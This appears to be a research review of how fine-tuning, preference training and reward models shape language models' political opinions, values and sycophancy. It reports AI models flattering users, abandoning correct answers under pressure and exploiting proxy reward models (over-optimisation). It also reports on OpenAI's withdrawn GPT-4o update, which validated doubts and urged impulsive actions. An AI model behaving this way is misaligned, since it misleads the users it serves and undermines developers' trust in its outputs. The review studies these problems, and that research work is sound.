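The labels are also ambiguous for some topics. One topic is just "racism", and Alpaca training raised the three-billion-parameter Llama's measured support for it by 13 points. GPT-4o may have counted answers as support when they treated racism as a serious problem.

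Model size made little difference. Averaged over the 11 topics, training on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 41 percentage points in both the three- and eight-billion-parameter Llama models. The increase was 34 points in the four-billion-parameter Qwen model and 30 in the eight-billion-parameter one. These models are all small, and larger ones might respond differently. However, *Value Drifts* cites a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that attributes the safety properties of Google's Gemini to fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning also matters a great deal in much larger models.

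### Why standard preference data has little effect

After fine-tuning the models, the researchers trained them on two widely used sets of preference comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the further changes in stance as minimal, which is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points on UltraFeedback. But one training method raised support for climate action by 27 points and cut neutral answers by 24 points, about as much as WildChat had raised them in the smaller Llama model. Standard preference data can evidently change some opinions substantially.

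The effect is probably weaker because the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets usually take the same position and differ mainly in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, training the model to prefer the clearer one does not directly favor a different position.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a large Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Training always favoured the supporting answer in one version of the experiment and the opposing answer in the other.

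They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version of the classic reward-model method, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO. DPO uses the starting model as a reference, whereas SimPO uses no reference and aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how many percentage points the favoured stance gained in the small Llama model that had first been trained on WildChat.

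| Method | Immigration, favouring support | Immigration, favouring opposition | Abortion, favouring support | Abortion, favouring opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |

DPO could push the model strongly in either direction, so fine-tuning doesn't permanently set a model's opinions. The researchers conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already tends to express and only partly shifts it towards others. The abortion results don't fit this conclusion well, because the model moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. It had been almost entirely neutral beforehand, which may have made it equally easy to move either way.

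The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in further runs they found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But the penalty in the main experiment was already weak. Its weight of 0.05 corresponds to β = 20 in the formula for reward training, so a reward gap of only 0.2 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e⁴, or about 55. If the reward model scored the favoured stance even slightly higher, the optimal model would almost always express it. PPO therefore probably stopped well short of the optimum.

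One likely reason is that PPO learns from answers the model writes during training, so a model that almost always gives neutral answers rarely produces a committed one for the reward model to score highly. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was also 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can change opinions dramatically with these settings, but not that it would change them more than the other methods under equal conditions.

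### Training on a known mix of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mix of opinions in the training data. They took survey questions to which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built 11 training sets, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% in the first set to 100% in the last, in steps of ten percentage points.

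To score a model, they counted the questions on which it gave each group's majority answer and ignored those on which it gave neither. If n₁ and n₂ are these counts, the agreement score is

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A model that gives the majority answer among Democrats to 80 of 100 questions, and the majority answer among Republicans to the other 20, scores 0.80. If 70% of its training examples gave the Democratic answer, training has amplified the imbalance by raising the Democratic share ten percentage points.

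Three base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, amplified the 70/30 imbalance on questions whose meaning the training set covered. Fine-tuning alone was enough to produce this effect, which is surprising because prediction loss is lowest when a model matches that split. The pattern remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities. Scoring only the likeliest answer could still explain part of the amplification, since a model that gives one answer a 70% probability will then choose it every time.

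The persona account is one possible explanation. If most examples sound like a Democrat, a model may learn to answer as a Democrat in general rather than learn a separate 70/30 split for each question. This fits the finding that the models' opinions also shifted, though less, on questions the training set didn't cover.

Models commonly amplify an imbalance in their training data, but the amount depends on the training method and on whether they reason before answering. The researchers followed fine-tuning with DPO, with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or with both. GRPO rewards an answer according to how it compares with the model's other answers to the same prompt. Sequences that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least. When models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

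### Whose preferences model-written text contains

A model that moves towards its fine-tuning data inherits human preferences only if that data reflects them. Alpaca's developers started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate about 52,000 examples from them. People wrote the questions in WildChat, but GPT-3.5 wrote the replies that models learn to imitate.

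The neutral stance in WildChat therefore comes from another assistant, not from the balance of opinion among users, the public or people who write web pages. It probably reflects how OpenAI decided that assistant should handle controversial questions. OpenAI's raters may have influenced it, but they worked under the company's instructions. A model trained on WildChat can closely match its training data without matching any of the three human baselines.

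Removing opinionated examples may not stop post-training from changing a model's opinions. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models to favour the answers of one of two groups, then used them as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, academic knowledge or school mathematics. None of the questions explicitly asked for an opinion. The researchers trained smaller student models on these answers, then measured the gap between students whose teachers had opposite opinions.

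The students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' for every benchmark, student model and pair of groups. The effect also appeared with written solutions to mathematics problems, so it can't come only from a habit of choosing certain answer numbers. The teachers' training was unusually one-sided, so ordinary assistants may pass on their opinions less strongly. But a developer who checks only the opinions expressed in a dataset could still miss a preference it passes on from the model that wrote it.

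Recent pre-training text includes some writing by models, so a base model may learn opinions from earlier assistants before its own post-training begins. This complicates the comparison between stages of training. To measure what a model inherits from people, researchers would need to record whether a person or a model wrote each document, as well as the position it takes.

### How much pre-training still matters

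A model can become far less willing to express an opinion during fine-tuning and still lean the same way when it does express one. The large changes reported in *Value Drifts* therefore don't necessarily contradict Ceron and colleagues' evidence that models' political leanings already exist after pre-training. Much of the change in *Value Drifts* was between taking a side and staying neutral, while Ceron and colleagues compared which side models took. *Value Drifts* didn't examine pre-training, so it can't show how much of a finished model's leaning began there.

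Pre-training doesn't appear to limit which side a model can take. Liu and colleagues produced Llama models with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99 by changing only the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on a balanced mix, most models didn't strongly favour either group. The researchers didn't score the base models, so we don't know how strongly they leaned before fine-tuning. Still, ordinary assistants may keep the leaning of their pre-training text largely because the usual post-training data leans the same way.

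Later training can hide an earlier preference without fully removing it. Researchers trained models towards one political leaning, then towards the other, and then scaled back the parameter changes from the final stage. Among models trained in two stages, those trained to lean Republican and then Democratic returned to the Republican answer on 59% of the questions where they had been giving the Democratic one. The figure was 48% for models trained in the opposite order, and 1% or less when both stages had the same leaning.

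The training method affects how easily a later stage overrides an earlier one. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix of examples brought every model back to about equal agreement with the two parties, however one-sided it had been. DPO on a balanced mix changed models' leanings little, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach equal agreement. In training sequences that included GRPO, some models never reached it. The researchers had added the preferences in these experiments themselves. If preferences from pre-training behave similarly, a neutral assistant could still retain much of its base model's leaning.

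Two assistants with the same score on a single survey may also differ in how firmly they hold their opinions. When a prompt told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing party's answer, Democratic-leaning models that had started out neutral switched on 39% of questions, compared with 14% for those that had been Democratic from the first stage.

### The loss of variety

Post-training can reduce the variety of a model's answers even if its average opinion stays the same. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the 100 replies that each model gave to the same question. The proportion of two-word sequences shared by a pair of replies was 8 to 14 times as high for post-trained models as for base models. This gap remained even though the researchers sampled the post-trained models at a high temperature to encourage variety.

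Similarly worded answers can express different opinions, but in this study the post-trained models' answers were also further from the human distributions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026), whom Grief-Albert and colleagues cite, likewise found that post-trained models underrepresent the range of human views on open questions.

The same paper cites work from 2025 and 2026 on "persona collapse", in which a model gives much the same answers whichever person it is told to play. A model that always gave each group's most common answer could produce both this collapse and the doubled differences between groups, because it would erase some differences and exaggerate others.

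Shared fine-tuning data can also make different models more alike. *Value Drifts* fine-tuned four models from two developers, with different pre-training, on WildChat. This raised the share of neutral answers on economic and social policy by 59 to 66 points in all four. Similar opinions among assistants are therefore weak evidence that models naturally converge on the same values as they improve. To test how much the shared data contributes, researchers could fine-tune copies of several base models on answers from different teachers, then check whether copies are more alike when they share a base model or when they share a teacher.

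## What reward models take from human comparisons and from their base models

Developers use a reward model to pass raters' preferences on to an assistant, so its scores should depend on what the raters chose. But a reward model starts out as an ordinary language model and keeps some of that model's biases after training. Two reward models trained on identical comparisons can therefore score the same answers differently if they started from different language models.

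### What comparisons leave open

To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model that already works as an assistant and replace its next-token output with a single number, the reward. ("Starting model" is a clearer name for this language model than "base model", which papers on reward models often use even when the model has been through post-training.) Training then lowers the loss −log P for each pair of answers, where P is the probability of the rater's choice, calculated from the two rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is two points higher than the other answer's, and 2.13 if it is two points lower.

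The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons leave much about the scores undetermined. Suppose no pair compares an answer that praises freedom with one that doesn't. Adding three points to every answer that praises freedom would then leave the loss unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine whether the reward model should add them. That may depend instead on the base model's existing associations.

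*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports an early sign of this. Its 25 reward models performed about equally well on familiar data but diverged on new data. Reward models agreed substantially less if their base models were pre-trained with different random seeds.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model can score any answer, including one that an assistant would almost never write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used this to examine ten leading open reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had trained two of the models on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma gave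 its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom".

Christian and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). They used the same ten reward models to rank 263 of these words under 54 prompts, half of which were requests for the best thing and half for the worst.

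The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the Gemma reward models did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Both reversed for "the worst thing". A reward model that gave the word "love" a high score whatever the question would not have produced that reversal.

Llama reward models favor agency only relative to Gemma reward models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Llama reward model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while those of a Gemma reward model included five communion words and no agency words.

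A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a less clear result. The Llama reward models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma ones did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing. This may reflect a general tendency to rank those words highly rather than a value.

Existing reward models also differ in size and in the comparisons used to train them, as well as in their starting models. Three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters, while all six Llama ones have eight billion or fewer. In the 2025 paper, a reward model's rank on a public leaderboard accounted for most of the similarity that the starting model seemed to explain.

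### Treating one model as a reward-trained version of another

Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) already showed it in the probabilities they assigned to 82 of the words. It appeared in both the base and assistant versions, so it began before post-training.

The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Under the formula for reward training with a KL penalty, the trained model π₂ gives each answer its probability under the starting model π₁, multiplied by exp(β r(y)) and divided by Z. Solving for the reward gives

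r(y) = (1/β) log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) + (1/β) log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, and 1/β only changes the scale, so the log ratio is enough to rank the answers. (The paper prints β where its formula implies 1/β, which doesn't affect the ranking.) This log ratio is called an implicit reward. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, the implicit reward describes what a developer would have to reward to turn Gemma into Llama.

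In practice, the plain log ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever use. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying it by the average of the two probabilities:

½(π₁ + π₂) × (log π₂ − log π₁).

The effect is clear with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Log ratio | Weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 20% | 60% | 1.10 | 0.44 |
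| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A fragment of code | 0.0000000001% | 0.000001% | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The fragment has by far the largest log ratio, although no user would ever notice the difference. Weighting by probability makes it negligible.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. The measure ranked those ten words highest. Swapping the two models only reverses the ranking.

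In the comparison between the small Gemma and Llama assistants, "Freedom" had the highest score among the 85,517 tokens they share, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a Markdown formatting symbol. The measure covered the whole shared vocabulary and didn't use the dictionary, so the researchers' choice of words can't explain this result.

### Identical comparisons, different starting models

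The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the same two small assistants and used identical comparisons and training settings for both. One set had about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, and the others were samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from a larger collection, Unified Feedback.

During training on Skywork, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models narrowed over about the first third and then stayed roughly constant. Each model moved towards the other's starting position. The Gemma reward model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama reward model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The comparisons evidently contained information about these values, but not enough to cancel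 the difference between the starting models.

More data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, and the source of the data made little difference. The researchers estimate that removing the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

That figure doesn't apply to other models. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma one. When it was trained on Skywork, its gap from the others didn't narrow, even after 106,000 comparisons. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text.

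The training method may also have made the starting models' influence last longer. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones. Training all the parameters might close the gap with fewer comparisons.

A similar effect appears in finished assistants. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, post-trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two sets of comparisons with each of two algorithms. The assistants then chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five. The researchers used the chosen phrases, such as "not amazing", to estimate how much weight each assistant gave to being informative and to being kind. Most of the change in these weights happened in the first quarter of training,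 and the starting model seemed to have a more lasting effect than the comparisons or the algorithm.

If a developer builds the reward model from the assistant's starting model, the assistant can inherit the same leaning twice, directly and through the reward model. Suppose that raters are indifferent between two answers, but the reward model retains some of that leaning, which adds c log π₀(y) to its score. The optimum is then proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + βc. With βc = 1, a 60/40 split in the starting model becomes 69/31, whereas a reward model that matched the raters' indifference would have left it at 60/40.

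These experiments establish that human comparisons don't fully determine a reward model's values, but not that either model family inherited its leaning from people. Christian and colleagues didn't measure how often praise for freedom or love appears in Llama's or Gemma's training text, and neither developer has published that text. The difference between the families could come from the documents, how the developers filtered them, or accidents of training like those in *Helping or Herding?*.

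### Whether the leanings grow with size

The 2026 paper also compared three Gemma 2 assistants, from two to 27 billion parameters, with seven Llama 3 assistants, from one to 70 billion. "Freedom" had a higher implicit reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings. With one exception, the gap between the two words grew with the size of either model when the other was held fixed.

The two families appear to move apart as they grow, but part of this may be sharpening, where each model puts more probability on the answer it already favours. In the table of invented probabilities, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" is 0.88. If each model's favourite rose from 60% to 80% and its other answer fell from 20% to 10%, the gap would more than double, to 1.87, without either model changing its favourite.

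The published scores fit this explanation. The score for "Love" against the same small Llama model goes from −0.39 with the smallest Gemma to −0.64 with the largest. If the largest Gemma answers "Love" almost every time, a score of −0.64 means the Llama model gives the same answer about 40% of the time. The two would then differ mainly in how often they give an answer that is common for both. The trend also comes from only one prompt and two words, and the 21 pairings reuse the same ten models.

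A growing gap here is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models' utilities converge, because "the greatest thing ever" has many acceptable answers, and model families can differ in which ones they favor.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that reward models' preference for left-leaning statements usually grew with model size. They trained Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters as reward models on four sets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward model scored left-leaning statements above matched right-leaning ones.

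The researchers did not determine the cause. It could plausibly be the starting model, since Ceron and colleagues found that Pythia's training corpus leans left on the issues they examined. A larger Pythia may have learned more of that leaning, or its scores may vary more on every subject. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so differences in style could also have affected the scores.

### Reward models and people

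The 2025 paper compared its ten reward models with people, but not on agency and communion. The human data came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items taken from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The data covered more than 7,000 items and 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users.

On average, a reward model and the website's users put about 65% of pairs of items in the same order (Kendall's tau = 0.29). Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs, so their rankings were more like each other's than like the users'.

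Some of the differences were large. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked around 200th for the users and 6,591st for the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that references to identity groups may appear often in the rejected answers of harmlessness data, which would teach a reward model to score the words themselves low. If so, the reward model has learned a preference from the comparisons that the raters did not intend to express.

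The users chose to visit the website, so they aren't a representative sample of any population. "Rank higher" can also mean "more important" as well as "better". The reward models tended to score common words above rare ones, even after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. This suggests that the starting model influenced the scores in another way, because training a model to predict text generally leads it to give common words higher probabilities.

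*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven other reward models with survey respondents. The study turned each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities and measured their distance from people's answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with one group of respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the models. The order of demographic groups from best to worst match was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

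Elle interprets this as a consistent social bias, but converting the scores to probabilities could produce some of it. A reward model whose scores lie close together gives every answer nearly the same probability, so it seems closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same effect in base models. Lower-income Americans were one of these evenly divided groups, and people with incomes below $30,000 were among the best matched in Elle's study.

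### Surface features in the comparisons

The preferences a reward model can learn depend on who made the comparisons, so no single "rater baseline" applies to all reward models. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) found that Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while the annotators of two research datasets prefer answers without them. Users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals. Across seven datasets, a few human-readable features accounted for most of the preferences the researchers could detect.

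Features that people don't value for their own sake can also predict their choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions in each pair were rewrites, the side effects of rewriting were roughly equal. Three people and four reward models judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Two of the reward models were built on Gemma and two on Llama, and all four had been trained on the Skywork comparisons.

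The reward models scored the version with list formatting higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, their choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for formatting, at about 15% of pairs, and highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than half.

The researchers traced part of this to the training comparisons. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% when only one used list formatting.

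The reward models didn't necessarily exaggerate these tendencies, because the test counts only which version scores higher. A reward model that had learned the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly would score the jargon version higher by log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. If the two versions differed in nothing else, the jargon version would score higher every time. If three judges each preferred jargon 54.4% of the time, their majority would choose it in about 57% of pairs, so a perfectly trained reward model's choice would still differ from the majority's in the other 43%.

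The direction of the preferences is better evidence of a real difference. In the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated with people's choices at −0.12 on average and with a strong reward model's choices at +0.36. People slightly disliked the features the reward model favoured, and counting narrow wins as full wins can't change the sign. But the people who judged these pairs weren't the ones whose choices are in the Skywork data, so some of the difference may be between two groups of people rather than between people and the model.

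Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the reward models by training them on new comparisons in which they had added a feature such as vagueness to the rejected answer. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and the average over the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Performance on a general test of reward models hardly changed. For list formatting, where the reward models had already been close to people, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

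### Values or style

Comparisons can't separate a value from a style if the two always occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models then learn the value or the style. A prompt described 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user between two AI tools. In one version, the user always preferred a formal tool that avoids harm to an informal one that is fair. The model then had to predict a choice with the styles swapped, between an informal tool that avoids harm and a formal one that is fair. If it picked the informal tool, it had generalised from the value rather than the style.

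Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the deeper value 30% of the time on average, and all nine were below 50%. Adding examples made no difference, as expected, because every example fits both explanations equally well. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%, and letting them reason first lowered it to 25%.

Size didn't reliably help either. In five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the smaller one followed the value more often in three. The largest difference was probably between the two Llama 3 models. The 8-billion-parameter model followed the value 37% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter model 24%.

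The value itself mattered more. Models followed tradition 51% of the time, well above their average for all values. As with the reward models, existing associations evidently affected what the models learned from the examples.

The experiment tests learning from examples in a prompt, which does not change the model's parameters. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat this as a substitute for retraining models on large sets of preferences, but a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons might generalise differently. Real comparisons also rarely tie a value to a style as completely as the experiment does.

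Nobody gave people the same task, so the 30% doesn't measure a gap between models and people. Participants who already knew which value a user held predicted that the user would follow it in 91% of cases. They didn't have to infer the value from the user's choices. That inference seems to be the hard part for models, since they also did well when the researchers named the values. Someone who saw only the formal tool win 40 times might reasonably conclude that the user likes formality.

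## Sycophancy and the gap between what people reward and what they endorse

An assistant is sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear, for example by praising a poem more because the user wrote it, or by apologising for a correct answer when the user doubts it. If raters prefer such answers, a sycophantic model has learned their preferences accurately. But the same raters might say they would rather have been corrected once they knew the facts. A model can therefore inherit the preferences people reward and still diverge from the ones they endorse, meaning those they would keep after learning the facts and thinking it over.

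### Early evidence on size and on raters

Perez and colleagues published an influential test of sycophancy in 2022, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reused. In the test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on a question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The 2022 study found that large base models already tended to agree with the user, and that training on human feedback neither added to this tendency nor removed it, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists the study among those that found more sycophancy in larger models. Another team reported the same trend in Google's PaLM in 2023, but a rerun of the language-processing questions on OpenAI's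 base models found little or no sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human comparisons favour agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the raters' choices with

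P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, αᵢ is the feature's weight, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

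In a second experiment, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored answers to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, partly because of a preference for fuller answers. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but the agreeing answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

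Crowd workers usually preferred the explained corrections too, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so they may have erred because they couldn't tell which answer was true, not because they enjoy agreement.

### Whose agreement the comparisons reward

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, using three sets of human comparisons. The last column of the table shows, for invalid claims about morality or relationships, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

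| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the idea that human feedback teaches flattery, because the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The HH-RLHF results fit that pattern, with a margin of 14.5 points on valid factual claims, but the Chatbot Arena results don't, because the margin there on invalid moral claims is the largest in the paper's main breakdown.

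The difference may be due to who the raters were. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so the model is agreeing with the same people who rate it. HH-RLHF's crowd workers were asked to judge as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

Models that act as judges can add a preference for agreement that people don't have. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested matched pairs of answers, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate. Three commercial models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

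The instructions given to a judge also affect sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values they considered likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validated the user's views. A small Llama model trained on such criteria wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and 20 randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions.

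### When a learned reward stops tracking the real one

A reward model only approximates what raters prefer, so training an assistant too hard on its scores can make the assistant's answers worse by the raters' own standards. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it with people would require many judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model. They used its scores, the "gold" reward, to choose the preferred answer in 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons. They then trained language models to score highly on a proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

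The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π₀),

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. (This β is unrelated to the one in the earlier reward formula.) The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and its height there is βd. Here is an invented example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and a proxy score that rises by 0.6 for each unit of d:

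| KL divergence | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 0 |

In the last row, the proxy's score is highest, but the language model is no better than it was at the start. A developer who saw only the proxy's score would have no reason to stop at the second row.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. If β falls to 0.15 in this example, the peak gold reward rises from 0.90 to 1.55 and comes at a KL divergence of 106 instead of 20. A larger reward model therefore allows more training before the gold reward declines.

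The size of the language model being trained mattered much less. A model with six billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. Their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. The larger model therefore didn't exploit the reward model's errors more than the smaller one did, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

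*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment covers only the mismatch between the reward model and the raters' choices. Those choices can also differ from what the raters actually want. Either mismatch could cause sycophancy. A reward model might exaggerate the raters' mild preference for agreement, but even a perfect one would reproduce that preference. A larger reward model would help only with the exaggeration.

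### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

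Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user feedback and later called this the wrong decision. Its published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

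This is a clear case of users rewarding behaviour that the developer didn't endorse. It is weaker evidence about what the users would endorse, because OpenAI didn't report asking the same people for a considered judgement later. The company also didn't publish a separate test of the thumbs-up reward, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

People don't always reward more sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made choices about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot. Participants found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic. An assistant's tone is also a poor guide to its effect on decisions. Even the ordinary version gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people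 with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect was weaker with the more sycophantic version.

### Where in training sycophancy appears

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models with three to eight billion parameters. These are the percentages for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3:

| Behaviour | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
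|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or avoids directness in personal advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with opinions came later, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

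This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out the influence of human raters. As the researchers acknowledge, much of the fine-tuning data came from other models that had been through preference training, so raters' preferences could have reached the new models indirectly.

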